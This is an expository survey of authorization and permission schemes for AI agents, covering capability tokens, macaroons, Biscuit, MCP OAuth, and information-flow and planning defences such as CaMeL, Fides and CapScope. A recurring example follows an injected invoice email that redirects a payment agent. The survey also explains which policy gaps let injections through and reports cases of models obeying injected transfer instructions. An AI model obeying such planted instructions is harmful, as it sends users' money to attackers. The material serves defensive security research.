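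Each agent that delegates signs the new token. When the assistant presents its token, the gateway works back through the chain to the supervisor. It checks every signature, compares each token's limits with those its parent had at the time of delegation, and confirms that no token is revoked. It then verifies the supervisor's token with the policy engine's public key. Because the gateway checks every token for revocation, revoking the supervisor's token disables the whole chain. Suresh and Gao do not let the gateway reuse an earlier validation of a chain, in keeping with Saltzer and Schroeder's warning about remembered checks. ACP likewise links each token to its parent with a hash and cancels all descendants of a revoked token.

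AGENTCAP's conditions have two limitations for the merchant. First, a child token must cover the same resource as its parent, so a supervisor that may pay all suppliers can't give a worker a token for just one. ACP, by contrast, lets a delegated agent receive any subset of the delegator's capabilities. Second, the conditions compare each child only with its parent. A supervisor limited to ten payments could give ten to each of three workers, and all three tokens would satisfy the inequalities even though they allow 30 payments in total. To hold the total to ten, the gateway would also have to count each worker's payments against the supervisor's budget.

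### Macaroons

AGENTCAP's gateway explicitly compares parent and child tokens. *Macaroons* (Birgisson, Politz and colleagues, 2014) instead builds the narrowing into the signature. A macaroon is a bearer token with a list of restrictions, called caveats, and its holder can add another caveat without contacting the service that issued the token.

The construction uses HMAC, a function that combines a secret key with a message to produce a short code. Without the key nobody can compute the code, and the code does not reveal the key. Suppose the merchant's bank issues macaroons and keeps a root key K. It gives each macaroon an identifier and computes

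s₀ = HMAC(K, identifier)

To restrict the macaroon to one supplier, the merchant uses s₀ as the key for the next code, and then does the same with the result to limit the amount:

s₁ = HMAC(s₀, "recipient = packaging supplier")

s₂ = HMAC(s₁, "amount ≤ 4,200 euros")

The agent receives the identifier, the two caveats and s₂, but not s₀ or s₁. It can add a third caveat, such as "before 11:00", by computing a new code with s₂ as the key and passing on that code in place of s₂. But it can't remove the limit on the amount, because a macaroon with only the first caveat needs the code s₁, which the agent can't compute from s₂. Changing the limit from 4,200 to 42,000 would also require s₁.

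When the bank receives the macaroon, it recomputes the chain from K and compares the final code with the one it received. It then checks that the payment satisfies every caveat, so a later, looser caveat has no effect. If the agent adds "amount ≤ 50,000 euros", a payment of 10,000 still fails the original limit.

The restrictions bind only those who never had the broader macaroon. The merchant still has s₀ and can make unrestricted payments. If the agent's runtime also holds s₀, an attacker who controls the runtime can ignore the narrower macaroon.

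A macaroon can also carry a third-party caveat, which makes it valid only with a second macaroon, called a discharge, from a named service. The merchant could require a discharge from its accounting system, which would issue it only after a person had approved the invoice. The client binds the discharge to the original macaroon before sending both, so that a dishonest recipient can't reuse the discharge elsewhere.

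The main drawback of macaroons is that only the issuing service can verify them, because verification requires K and anyone with K can also forge macaroons. Birgisson and colleagues accepted this limitation because HMAC was fast. On their server, an HMAC took 2.8 microseconds, while signing with RSA, a common public-key method, took 458. That advantage matters less for today's agents, since AGENTCAP's entire verification, including a public-key signature, takes about 80 microseconds.

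### Biscuit and other public-key chains

Biscuit, an open-source token format now maintained at the Eclipse Foundation, still lets holders add restrictions offline, but anyone who knows the root public key can verify a token. The issuer signs an initial block of permissions. Biscuit's reference code shows that each block comes with a new public key, and the token ends with the secret key that matches the last block's public key. To add a restriction, the holder signs another block with that secret key and replaces it with a new one. The next holder never sees the old secret key, so it can't remove the last block and continue from the one before.

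With Biscuit, the merchant's bank, its accounting system and an outside auditor could all verify the same token without gaining the ability to forge one. Biscuit also has a logic language for writing restrictions.

*AIP* (Prakash, 2026) builds an agent identity protocol on Biscuit. The chain starts with a person or system that sets the permitted tools, a spending limit, a maximum delegation depth and an expiry. Each delegating agent adds a signed block with narrower limits and a stated purpose. In Prakash's Rust implementation, a token grew from 520 bytes with no delegations to 2,448 with five, and verification time rose from 0.19 to 0.75 milliseconds. In ten runs with a real model and two agents, the protocol accounted for 2.35 milliseconds of an average total of 2,749.

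Prakash tested six kinds of attack 100 times each, and AIP rejected all 600 attempts. The 100 repetitions of each attack used the same method, so this is closer to six passed tests than to 600. Ordinary signed JWTs stopped four of the six kinds. They missed excessive delegation depth and a blank statement of purpose, which break rules that AIP adds. The results show that the AIP software enforces its own format correctly.

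Birgisson and colleagues let each service define its own language for caveats, and their examples include expiry times and restricted arguments. These examples count against Prakash's further argument that macaroons can express only simple conditions, not time limits or restrictions on a tool's arguments. When several organisations have to check the same token, the stronger reason to choose a public-key design is that it prevents verifiers from forging tokens.

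### OAuth and the Model Context Protocol

Most agents that use tokens today get them through OAuth. Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026), part of the July 2026 version of the specification, describes how. Suppose the merchant's payment tool runs on a remote MCP server:

1. The agent's client sends a request without a token. The server refuses it and tells the client where to find the authorization server, which issues tokens.
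2. The client asks the authorization server for access to this particular MCP server, usually with a narrow set of scopes. A scope is a label for a kind of access, such as `files:read`.
3. The merchant logs in through a browser and approves.
4. The client receives an access token and sends it with every later request.

The MCP server must reject any token issued for a different server. If it calls another service, such as the bank, it must obtain a separate token instead of forwarding the client's. A dishonest server therefore can't use a client's token at another server. The July version also requires clients to check which authorization server sent a response, when the response identifies it. *The Anatomy of MCP Authorization* (Dissanayaka, 2026) describes this as a defence against an attacker who mixes up responses from two authorization servers.

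All of this is optional, and the specification applies only to servers reached over the web. A server running as a program on the agent's own machine takes its credentials from its environment. Prakash cites a 2025 scan of roughly 2,000 MCP servers, which found no authentication on any of them. That scan predates the current version of the specification, so it is weak evidence of current adoption.

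The specification also leaves much of the decision about a particular payment to the server's developer. Suresh and Gao note that MCP sets no standard for declared intent, the provenance of arguments, required earlier steps or forbidden combinations of permissions. A scope that allows payments would normally cover payments to anyone, but the July text lets a server choose the required scopes based on a request's arguments, so a developer could demand an extra scope for payments above 5,000 euros. When the agent lacks a scope, the client is supposed to request the missing one together with those it already had. A token can therefore become broader during a job, whereas AGENTCAP issues a narrow token for each call.

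Delegation is the other gap. According to Prakash, only the authorization server can narrow an OAuth token, not its holder, and the token doesn't record which agents passed the task along. If the merchant's supervisor gives a job to a worker that then calls the payment server, OAuth authenticates the worker's call but doesn't show that the supervisor delegated the job. Prakash suggests using OAuth for the connection and a delegation chain alongside it. Birgisson and colleagues had earlier proposed making OAuth tokens into macaroons so that holders could add caveats to them.

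### How much can a tool check on its own?

A tool can verify a signed token without contacting the issuer, which can make the whole check look stateless (in need of no record of earlier requests). Some of the questions a payment tool has to answer do need such a record:

| Question | Information needed besides the token |
|---|---|
| Did the issuer sign these fields? | The issuer's public key |
| Has the token expired? | A clock |
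| Does it cover this action and resource? | The call |
| Has anyone revoked it? | A current list of revocations |
| Is any of its call budget left? | A count of earlier calls |
| Has anyone already used this single-use token? | A list of used tokens |
| Did the receiver issue this challenge, and is it still unused? | A list of outstanding challenges |

If several gateways accept the same token, they have to share the revocation list, the counts and the records of used tokens. Otherwise, an agent allowed one payment could make one at each gateway. Simultaneous requests can cause errors even with a shared count.

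In ACP's proof of possession, the receiver deletes each challenge after use, so it must store the challenge until then. If one server issues the challenge and another receives the reply, both need access to the same store. Fernandez nevertheless calls the scheme stateless, saying that it creates no sessions and keeps nothing on the server between requests. AGENTCAP needs records even to issue a token, because its policy engine checks which tokens the agent already holds in that session.

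A designer can do without some of these records by accepting weaker guarantees. Prakash prefers tokens that last under an hour to a revocation system, and acknowledges that an attacker can replay a captured token until it expires. AIP's verifier also doesn't add up what the agent has spent, so an agent could present a token with a 50-cent spending ceiling many times. Prakash leaves tracking the total to the runtime. For invoice payments, the verifier's lack of a running total would be a serious weakness unless the payment service kept its own.

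As a compromise, Birgisson and colleagues let a macaroon require a recent discharge from a revocation service, perhaps one valid for only a few seconds. The revocation service keeps the revocation list, so the payment tool doesn't need one, but the client has to contact the service regularly, and payments stop if it goes down.

Short token lifetimes reduce the need for revocation but don't remove it. Suppose the gateway doesn't check a revocation list, and the merchant discovers the fraud one second after the policy engine issues a token. A one-hour token would leave the thief almost the full hour to use it. A 30-second token would leave 29 seconds, which is still plenty of time for a program to make one payment.

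### When the signing key is stolen

Expiry and budgets offer no protection if a thief copies the policy engine's private key, because the thief can then sign new tokens with any expiry, budget or recipient. Fernandez describes the exposure as the time between compromise and revocation. If someone steals the key at 9:00 on Monday and the merchant revokes it at 15:00 on Tuesday, the thief has 30 hours to issue tokens that no tool can distinguish from genuine ones.

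Revoking a stolen key protects a tool only after the tool has received the revocation. A tool that checks tokens entirely offline will keep accepting tokens signed with the stolen key, so it has to fetch the key's status periodically, and the interval between fetches adds to the exposure. In ACP, a tool that has received the revocation rejects every token signed with the old key, regardless of the token's date. This blocks the thief's unused tokens, but also the merchant's genuine ones, which the policy engine then has to replace. It does not reverse payments that have already gone through. During a planned key change, ACP lets both the old and new keys work for up to seven days, but it allows no such overlap after a theft.

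ACP keeps each institution's main private key in a hardware security module, a device that can sign with a key without releasing it. Tools also need the correct public key. If an attacker substitutes another key during the initial setup, the tools will accept the attacker's tokens and reject the merchant's. Fernandez assumes that this first exchange is authentic, which the protocol can't verify for itself. A bank's own daily limit on transfers would still work if the private key were stolen or the public key substituted, because the limit doesn't depend on the token.

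### What a valid token proves

If the issuer's signing key is safe, a valid token proves that the issuer granted a specific authority and that nobody has changed the grant since. Proof of possession also proves that the request came from someone with the holder's private key. Neither proves that the payment is sensible or that the merchant wants it.

A valid token could authorize payment of a registered supplier's invoice for packaging that never arrived, and ScopeGate would also allow the payment. Prakash explicitly excludes harmful use of a permitted tool from what AIP's tokens cover. Dissanayaka makes the same point about a valid OAuth grant: "It does not tell you the agent should have wanted it."

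Adding a purpose to the token doesn't solve this, because a misled agent can state an acceptable one. AIP's rule against a blank purpose ensures only that the field contains some text. AIP's optional completion record, which an agent signs when it finishes a task, has a similar limit. By default the agent reports its own results, so its signature shows who made the report but not whether the packaging arrived. The delegating agent or an outside verifier can check the result and add a signature, but only after the supplier has been paid.

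## How the limits in a token are set, and how they perform in tests

A signature protects whatever limits the issuer wrote, including bad ones. Before the merchant's agent pays an invoice, a person or program has to decide which recipients and amounts the agent's permission covers. An operator can write the rules in advance. A language model can derive them from the user's request before reading any email. Software can trace each argument value to its source and accept only values from sources the merchant trusts. Many current systems combine these methods.

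Suppose the merchant tells the agent to pay the packaging supplier's latest invoice, and the invoice arrives in the email with the new account number.

| How the limit is set | What the limit might be | Payment to the new account |
|---|---|---|
| An operator writes it in advance | The recipient must be on a fixed list of accounts | Deny |
| A model derives it from the request | The recipient must match the supplier register | Deny |
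| A model derives it from the request | The recipient must match the invoice | Allow |
| Software traces the value | The recipient must appear in a trusted source | Deny |

The request names a supplier but no account, so a model given only the request has to guess where the account number should come from. Both guesses in the table are sensible readings of what the merchant said, but one of them pays the thief. The drawback of the three refusals is that they would also stop payment to a supplier that really had changed banks.

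### AGENTCAP's rules for issuing a token

In AGENTCAP, Suresh and Gao combine hand-written rules with tracing. The policy engine checks seven conditions in order before it signs a token, and a single failure stops it:

1. The agent is not in the sandbox, where AGENTCAP puts agents after repeated anomalies.
2. The tool corresponds to a capability in the operator's catalogue.
3. Every protected argument has an acceptable source.
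4. The policy lists the agent's declared intent as a permitted use of this capability.
5. The agent's trust score, which falls after refusals and other anomalies, is high enough.
6. The agent already holds a valid token from this session for each prerequisite step. In the sample banking policy, it needs one for reading the balance before it can get one for sending money.
7. The new token would not complete a forbidden combination with the tokens the agent already holds.

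The fraudulent invoice can satisfy six of these conditions. The agent has a good record, has checked the balance, and truthfully declares that it is paying a bill. Only the third condition concerns the account number.

For that condition, the policy's author marks certain arguments as protected and sorts the agent's sources into trusted and untrusted. The user's instruction and selected fields that the application maintains are trusted, while free text that the agent retrieves is untrusted. AGENTCAP records the values that each source supplies during the run and rejects a protected argument if only untrusted sources support it.

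The supplier's old account number is in the merchant's register, so it passes even if the email also mentions it. The new number appears only in the email, so the policy engine issues no token for it. If the merchant phones the supplier and then types the new number into the request, the payment can go ahead without a policy change, whereas ScopeGate's fixed list of recipients would need an update first.

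The rule checks where a value came from, not whether it is the right value for this invoice. Paying the packaging bill to the cleaning company's registered account would satisfy it. The sample policy also checks only the recipient, so an email could inflate the amount and the payment would still pass.

Hand-written rules can also contradict each other. Suresh and Gao built an analyser that examines a whole policy before anyone uses it. In a customer-service policy with eight capabilities, it found that no agent could ever get permission to delete a customer, because the rules on prerequisites conflicted with the rules on forbidden combinations.

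### AGENTCAP's results, and what they depend on

Suresh and Gao tested AGENTCAP on two public benchmarks. AgentDojo simulates banking, travel, Slack and office work, with 97 ordinary tasks and 949 cases in which an attacker has planted an injection. InjecAgent has 1,054 attacked cases, and Suresh and Gao added 51 clean ones. The attack success rate is the share of attacked cases in which the agent carries out the attacker's action. Each pair of figures below gives the result without AGENTCAP first, then with it.

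| Benchmark and model | Attack success | User's task completed under attack | Loss on clean tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo, GPT-4o | 45.63% → 5.09% | 73.61% → 74.88% | 3.1 points |
| AgentDojo, GPT-5.4 | 33.23% → 0% | 75.68% → 75.04% | 7.2 points |
| InjecAgent, GPT-4o | 23.24% → 8.63% | 74.10% → 69.92% | 3.9 points |
| InjecAgent, GPT-5.4 | 11.95% → 0% | 72.96% → 69.92% | 2.0 points |

The losses on clean tasks are small in absolute terms, at three and seven tasks out of 97 on AgentDojo and two and one out of 51 on InjecAgent. Suresh and Gao ran each condition only once, so some of these differences may be due to chance, though the large falls in attack success are much less likely to be.

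Some of the attacks that still worked against GPT-4o aimed only to change the text of the agent's reply, which a check on tool calls doesn't cover. Others changed an argument that the policy did not protect. In the rest, the policy protected the argument, but the attacker's value arrived through a field that the policy's author had left unlabelled.

Unprotected arguments and unlabelled fields are gaps in the policy. Suresh and Gao wrote the policies before the runs and did not change them in response to the results, so the same gaps were presumably there when GPT-5.4 scored zero. That score was partly due to the model, which resisted the attacks that would have exploited those gaps.

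Suresh and Gao wrote the policies by hand from the tool descriptions and the benchmark's own list of user tasks. This gave the policies an advantage that a merchant's would lack, because a merchant can't list in advance everything it will ask an agent to do.

The attackers also didn't adapt to the defence. *AutoDojo* (2026), a benchmark that generates its attacks, gives some idea of how much this can matter. It tested the model DeepSeek-v4-Pro behind PIGuard, a filter that screens incoming text for injections. Fixed attacks never succeeded, but AutoDojo's succeeded 8.2% of the time. That result doesn't apply directly to AGENTCAP, because a filter has to recognise hostile wording and AGENTCAP's rules ignore wording. An adaptive attacker would have to look for an unprotected argument or an unlabelled field instead. Suresh and Gao leave testing AGENTCAP against such attackers to future work.

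### Progent: a model writes the rules

In *Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025), a model first drafts the rules from only the user's request and the list of tools. The rules set conditions on tool names and arguments, and the model may propose changes as the agent learns more. Changes that only narrow what the rules allow take effect automatically, but any expansion that a solver detects needs approval.

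This guarantees that permissions never grow without approval, but a narrower permission can still be the wrong one. Suppose the first set of rules lets the agent pay any account because the merchant's request didn't include an account number. After the agent reads the email, the model limits payments to the account named there, which belongs to the thief. The solver correctly classes this change as a narrowing, and the agent can now pay only the thief's account. If the first rules had allowed no payments, adding that account would have been an expansion, and an approver could have stopped it.

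With GPT-4o on AgentDojo, 39.9% of attacks succeeded without Progent and 1.0% with it. On another benchmark, ASB, Progent cut the attack success rate from 70.3% to 3.9%. Shi and colleagues ran these tests in a pessimistic setting, in which the system approved every expansion automatically. The low rates therefore came from the quality of the rules that the model wrote, not from the guarantee. The initial rules alone reduced AgentDojo's rate to 2.5%. When a person reviewed the initial rules and every expansion, the rate fell to zero. Only 6% of changes were expansions, so the reviewer had few changes to check.

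Studies disagree on whether Progent reduces the number of tasks agents complete. Shi and colleagues report that agents completed about as many tasks with Progent as without it. Suresh and Gao ran the released software on the same 949 attacks as AGENTCAP, also with GPT-4o, and found that the two systems had matching attack success rates but that agents completed fewer tasks with Progent. Without attacks, they completed 68.04% of tasks with Progent and 78.35% with AGENTCAP. Under attack, they completed 59.64% and 74.88%. Suresh and Gao found that Progent's rules often limited arguments to values the model had predicted, and so blocked legitimate calls with other values. They have a rival system to promote, but their explanation is plausible, and independent tests on harder tasks gave similar results.

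### CapScope: separate permissions for each agent

Progent's tests mostly used one set of rules for a whole job. When several agents share a job, a single set has to permit everything that any of them needs. *Authority Is Not a String* (Bouras, Dai and Mechtaev, 2026) addresses this problem with CapScope, a system for agents that repair software.

Before any agent opens a file, a model receives the developer's request and the names of the project's files, but not their contents. It predicts which files and commands the task will need. Ordinary code validates the prediction and makes it a fixed limit on permissions for the whole task, so nothing the agents read later can expand it. An orchestrating agent then divides up the work, and each worker gets only the permissions within that limit that its step requires. For example, the worker that fixes the bug can edit source files, but the worker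 that runs the tests can't.

Bouras and colleagues tested this on five small Python repairs. They planted an injection in one of five places, such as the project's documentation or the output of its tests. Each injection was a request for an action that could be routine in another job, such as running a utility from the project. They ran every combination three times, for a total of 75 runs per condition.

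| Condition | Runs in which the injected action took effect | Repairs completed | Mean time |
|---|---|---|---|
| No policy | 47 | 72 | 145 seconds |
| Fixed list of forbidden actions | 46 | 70 | 140 seconds |
| One policy per task, shared by all agents | 33 | 68 | 194 seconds |
| CapScope | 3 | 68 | 316 seconds |

The fixed list barely helped because it covered familiar dangers, such as deleting everything or reading secret keys, and the injected actions looked like ordinary project work. The shared policy helped more because it removed permissions that the repair didn't need. CapScope also denied each agent the permissions that only other agents needed.

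The three remaining attacks all came through an instruction file that loads automatically. Bouras and colleagues trace such failures to two causes. Sometimes a worker receives more access than its step needs, such as a whole directory instead of one file. Sometimes the injected text influences how the orchestrator describes a subtask, and the worker then receives the permission the attacker wanted. An allowed test command can also run hostile code from the project. CapScope leaves that risk to a sandbox.

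CapScope failed to complete seven repairs. In two, the initial prediction had left out permission to edit the source file, so the fix was impossible. In two others, the test runner proposed the right edit, but it never reached the worker that could make it. The other three ran out of time, although their tests were passing at the end.

Much of the extra time seems to come from agents retrying after a refusal. The model proposed the injected action in 34 of CapScope's runs, and did so repeatedly in 27 of them. Five runs that reached the 900-second limit also raised the mean (the median was 208 seconds). A developer at a keyboard might have stopped the retries, but no one was available to do so in these runs.

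The gap between 33 and 3 is too large to be due to chance, even with one model and so few tasks. But a model can predict which files it will need more easily for a one-line fix than for a large redesign, so a frozen ceiling will probably be too low more often in general than it was in these repairs.

The merchant could use the same division and give the agent that reads email no permission to pay. A hidden instruction to send money would then reach an agent that can't carry it out. But the email agent still has to pass an account number to the agent that pays, and the division doesn't show that the number is false.

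### ToolFence: a source for every argument

Li, Cao and Xiao (2026), in *ToolFence*, also derive permissions from the request alone, but specify where each argument must come from. A model reads the request and trusted descriptions of the tools, and writes a plan of permitted calls. Each argument in the plan has one of three bindings:

- An attested value must exactly match one in the user's request or in a trusted record that the system fixed beforehand.
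- A derived value must appear in the output of a named tool, in a named field, during the current session.
- A free value can be anything, because the argument isn't sensitive.

Each permission also covers a set number of uses and a stage of the task. A program without a language model checks every call against the plan. If a call needs a permission that the plan lacks, a separate model reviews the tool and the proposed bindings, and can grant the permission for this task. The agent then has to propose the call again and pass the ordinary check.

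In the paper's main example, a user asks an agent to pay the recipient named in a particular bill, and a message from elsewhere supplies a different account. ToolFence blocks that account because it didn't come from the bill. This protects a genuine bill from interference but doesn't protect against a false one. If the plan requires the packaging supplier's account to come from the invoice email, the new number passes, but if the plan requires it to come from the merchant's register, the payment fails.

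Li, Cao and Xiao report that no AgentDojo attacks succeeded against ToolFence with any of four models. With Qwen3-max, the attack success rate fell from 21.2% to zero, while completion of clean tasks fell from 66.3% to 64.3%. Results were weaker on AgentLAB, where attackers spread an injection over several records that the agent encounters during a long task, and the attack success rate fell from 76.3% to 29.4%. The AgentLAB attacks were prepared in advance against a different model, so they did not adapt to ToolFence either.

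The most informative tests removed parts of the system. On ASB with Llama 3.3 70B, the full system had an attack success rate of 5.1% and completed 44.3% of users' tasks under attack. Without the bindings on arguments, attack success rose to 24.0%. Without the reviewer, attack success stayed low at 4.8%, but task completion fell to 35.8%, below the 40.1% with no defence. So the bindings provided most of the security, and the plan was too narrow to be useful unless the reviewer could extend it.

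In a separate test, ToolFence's full set of checks admitted five of 285 unauthorized proposals. All five came from one task, in which the user's own request gave the attacker's account number as a new landlord's. AGENTCAP would presumably have the same problem, because it also trusts the user's instruction. If the merchant copied the false account number from the email into the request, AGENTCAP would treat the number as authorized by the merchant.

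### CaMeL and Fides: labels that follow the data

When the agent proposes a call, AGENTCAP and ToolFence check whether an argument's value appears in the sources. Information-flow control instead labels data when it first arrives and carries those labels through every later step.

CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues published in 2025, also separates planning from reading. As *CaMeLoT* (2026) describes it, a planning model sees only the user's request and writes a program in a restricted form of Python. A second model, which has no tools, extracts facts from untrusted text when the program calls for them. An interpreter runs the program and makes the tool calls. It tags each value with its sources and the people who may read it, and checks these tags against policies before making a call.

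For the supplier's invoice, the program might open the email, have the second model extract the account number and amount, and call `send_payment`. A hidden instruction to forward the merchant's mailbox can't add a step, because the program was already written. The false account number still reaches the payment call, but it is tagged as coming from an email, so a policy can block the call.

Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, describe a more flexible design from Microsoft called Fides. It labels data as trusted (T) or untrusted (U). Anything made from both is untrusted:

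T ⊔ U = U

The symbol ⊔ stands for combining two labels. A language model can mix everything it reads, so once untrusted text enters the planning model's context, all its later proposals are untrusted too. Fides delays this by storing untrusted text in variables. The planning model can pass a variable by name to a tool or to an isolated second model without seeing the content. It can also open the variable, but it then loses permission to take consequential actions such as payments.

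How Fides treats the new account number depends on the policy. The policies Costa and colleagues tested covered the context in which the agent decided on a call, but not the call's arguments. Under such a policy, the planner could pass the email's account number to `send_payment` in an unopened variable, and the payment would go through. A stricter policy that also requires trusted arguments would refuse the new account, but it would also refuse an amount that came only from the invoice.

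Fides can also limit the second model to a fixed set of answers. A yes or no carries one bit, which is too little to hold a hidden instruction, so a policy may let the planner act on it. Similarly, the second model could be limited to choosing from the merchant's list of registered suppliers. A dishonest email could then influence which supplier gets paid but could not introduce a new account.

Costa and colleagues tested Fides with its policy checks on and found no real successful injections on AgentDojo, compared with 152 for a basic agent without checks. AgentDojo's automatic scoring had counted three against Fides, but the researchers discounted such cases after reading them. In some instances they did so because the policy permitted the action, so the zero means that no attack broke the policy.

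In banking, the checks reduced the basic agent's task completion rate from 98.8% to 37.5%. Fides completed 52.5% of the tasks with checks. Many of the failures were by design. For example, a user might ask the agent to read a file and follow its instructions, but opening the file removes the agent's permission to make a payment.

CaMeL's more recent results follow the same pattern. Li, Cao and Xiao reran it on AgentDojo and recorded no successful attacks, but with Qwen3-max it completed only 43.1% of clean tasks, compared with 66.3% for an undefended agent. It also took nearly 13 times as long as the undefended agent, while ToolFence took 1.63 times as long. Part of the difficulty is that CaMeL's planner has to write code to handle a tool's output before it has seen any. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026), which extends CaMeL to several agents, found that the extended version needed full descriptions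 of the tools' output formats to complete a reasonable share of tasks. Developers can write these descriptions once for each set of tools.

Separating the two models is not enough to stop injections without the policy checks. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) reran CaMeL with those checks off, and in one group of tests 138 of 141 injections succeeded. In another test, the user asked the agent to follow a file's instructions precisely. The planner wrote a program with an instruction for each tool so that it could carry out whatever the file said, and this gave the attacker control of the tools. With the checks on, CaMeL blocked every attack but completed far fewer tasks.

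The same paper compares the few injections that still counted as successes in tests of four systems. It finds that the same kinds of case recur, though not every system had every kind, and treats them as a general limit of information-flow defences. CaMeL's original tests had two kinds. In one, the agent quoted hotel reviews word for word, which AgentDojo's automatic scoring counted as a successful attack. The other was a payment directed by a document, which CaMeL's designers do not try to stop. When a user asks an agent to pay whatever a bill says, the labels correctly show that the account number came from the bill, which is what the user asked for.

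### Narrow limits and wide ones

AgentDojo understates how much usefulness an agent loses under narrow limits. Li, Wen and colleagues (2026) found in *AgentDyn* that only 6 of AgentDojo's 97 tasks require an agent to change its plan after seeing new information. In the others, a defence can do well by fixing the plan at the start and refusing everything else. They wrote 60 longer tasks in which the agent has to replan and follow at least one helpful instruction from a third party. For example, a website might require the agent to log in with a code that arrives by email.

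With no attack under way, undefended agents completed 10% to 60% of these tasks, depending on the model. CaMeL completed none with any of the four models, because its program can't include steps that nobody foresaw. Progent can update its rules, but it completed only 3% to 25%. With larger sets of tools, it gave agents the wrong permissions, and the errors built up until it had blocked almost every useful tool.

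The test was hard on these defences. Every task required replanning, which a merchant's routine invoices probably would not. Li, Wen and colleagues also told the agents not to ask the user for confirmation, because agents that stopped to ask left tasks unfinished. But an agent with narrow permissions is supposed to ask when something unforeseen happens. The trade-off between security and task completion may also be less severe than CaMeL's results suggest. *The LLMbda Calculus* reports that another system, RANDORI, achieved near-perfect security while completing as many tasks as an undefended agent.

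Wide limits also make attacks easier. *AutoDojo* grouped banking tasks by how much the user's request left for the agent to decide. Against an undefended Gemini 2.5 Flash, its attacks succeeded 66.7% of the time on the most open requests and 13.9% on fully specified ones. A request such as "Pay 4,200 euros to the packaging supplier's registered account" leaves an attacker little to change, but "Deal with today's supplier email" may require payments, replies and new contacts. The permissions for those also cover most of what a thief would want to do.

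One response is to start with narrow limits and let a person widen them when necessary. Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, argue that researchers should judge defences by how much human approval they require. They point out that earlier studies compared a defended agent that could never ask for help with an undefended one that never needed permission. But many products already ask a person to approve consequential actions, and a good policy can remove some of those requests.

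Prudentia builds on Fides and tells the planner about the policies, so that it can avoid calls that would need approval. On AgentDojo, it completed up to 9% more tasks than Fides without any human help, and reduced approvals by a factor of up to 1.9. It can also ask the user to endorse a piece of data instead of approving each action based on it, so an email containing ten jobs can need one endorsement instead of ten approvals.

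That saving could cost the merchant money. Suppose an email contains ten invoices, one with a false account number. If the merchant endorses the email, all its contents become trusted, including that number, and the agent can make all ten payments. Approving each payment separately would show the merchant every account number, but this helps only if the merchant compares them with the register. Li, Cao and Xiao note that users accept the vast majority of permission prompts.

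## Scoring the risk of a single request

A rule or token treats every payment it covers the same way. If the merchant's agent may pay the packaging supplier's registered account, it can do so from the office network on a Tuesday morning or from an unfamiliar one at 3 a.m. on a Sunday. The second payment is more suspicious, but banning night-time payments or unfamiliar networks would hinder a merchant who does the books late or travels. A risk score lets a check use such weak signals without treating any as decisive. Each signal adds points, and the check compares the total with two thresholds to decide whether to allow the call, hold it for a person or refuse it.

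A risk score supplements permission. In ACP, Fernandez's protocol, the engine first verifies the agent's identity and capability token, then scores only the calls that the token covers.

The idea of scoring each request's risk comes from work on government secrets. In 2004 JASON, a group of scientists who advise the US government, argued in *Horizontal Integration* that fixed clearances kept information from people who needed it. They proposed measuring the risk of each disclosure, deciding how much total risk was acceptable, and sharing out that total as tokens to spend on access. In *Fuzzy Multi-Level Security* (2007), Cheng, Rohatgi and colleagues estimated risk as the probability of a leak multiplied by the damage it would do. Their system granted access when the risk was low, refused it when the risk was high, and could grant it with extra safeguards in between. Security engineers call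 this risk-adaptive access control.

### ACP's formula

ACP gives each request a score from 0 to 100:

RS = min(100, B + F_res + F_ctx + F_hist + F_anom)

| Term | What it covers | Example values |
|---|---|---|
| B | The kind of action | Reading 0, payment 35 |
| F_res | The resource | Public 0, sensitive 15, restricted 45 |
| F_ctx | The circumstances | Outside working hours 15, network outside the company 20 |
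| F_hist | The agent's recent history | Needs a record of earlier requests |
| F_anom | Unusual patterns in the agent's requests | Needs a record of earlier requests |

At the standard setting, ACP approves scores up to 39, escalates scores from 40 to 69 and refuses scores of 70 or more. Suppose the merchant labels its bank account as sensitive, and the agent has no history that would add points. The 4,200-euro invoice then scores as follows:

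| When and where the agent makes the call | Sum | Score | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working hours, office network | 35 + 15 | 50 | Escalate |
| Outside hours, office network | 35 + 15 + 15 | 65 | Escalate |
| Outside hours, unfamiliar network | 35 + 15 + 15 + 20 | 85 | Refuse |

With these values, ACP never approves a payment from a sensitive account without involving a person. It refuses every payment from a restricted account, because the first two terms already add up to 80.

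### What the points stand for

The weights are set by judgement, not estimated from records of past fraud. The scores only rank requests by risk, and the accuracy of that ranking depends on how well the weights were chosen. A score of 70 does not mean a 70% chance of harm, or twice the risk of a score of 35.

Adding the terms also assumes that they don't interact. Suppose 2% of payments made at night are fraudulent, compared with 1% during the day. The expected loss at night is then higher by half a euro for a 50-euro invoice and by 42 euros for a 4,200-euro invoice. Multiplying, as Cheng, Rohatgi and colleagues do, would reflect that difference, but ACP adds 15 points in both cases. The sum can also count one fact twice. An owner who works from home in the evening gets 35 points for being outside working hours and outside the company's network, although both have the same harmless cause.

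The formula has no term for the recipient or the amount, which is a more serious problem for payments. Fernandez demonstrated ACP with a small language model, DeepSeek-R1:8B, that could look up the weather and transfer money. The weather results contained an injected instruction to send 9,999 dollars to an attacker. The model followed the instruction twice, and ACP refused both transfers with a score of 80. The model then proposed a legitimate transfer of 50 dollars to a savings account, which ACP also scored at 80 and refused.

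Fernandez explains that the demonstration labelled every account as restricted, and that a real deployment would label a savings account as sensitive. The transfer would then score 50 and go to a person. But better labels wouldn't help with the supplier's invoice, because the resource is the merchant's own bank account no matter who receives the money. The merchant would need ACP's separate beneficiary check, or a check like ScopeGate's, alongside the score.

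Fernandez also tested how much the choice of thresholds matters, using 20 requests built for the experiments. Five settings moved the thresholds by up to ten points in either direction. ACP escalated or refused 15 requests at the strictest setting, 14 at the default and 12 at the loosest. No request that the default approves could become a refusal at another setting, because the default approves nothing that scores above 39 and a ten-point shift leaves the threshold for refusal at 60 or higher. The absence of such refusals therefore doesn't support the default, as Fernandez takes it to. The test also counted a request as legitimate if the default approved it, so it can't show whether any setting separates good payments from bad ones.

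### A fixed formula or a trained model

Fernandez prefers a fixed formula because anyone who has the request, the policy and the relevant records can recompute the decision. If the merchant asks why the agent couldn't pay on Sunday night, the company can show them four numbers and a threshold. A company can also freeze a machine-learning model and sign a log of its inputs and outputs, so Fernandez goes too far in saying that such a model can't produce the fixed, signed record institutions need. But the model doesn't provide a short derivation that an auditor can check by hand. A reproducible decision can still be wrong, and ACP would refuse the same 50-dollar transfer every time.

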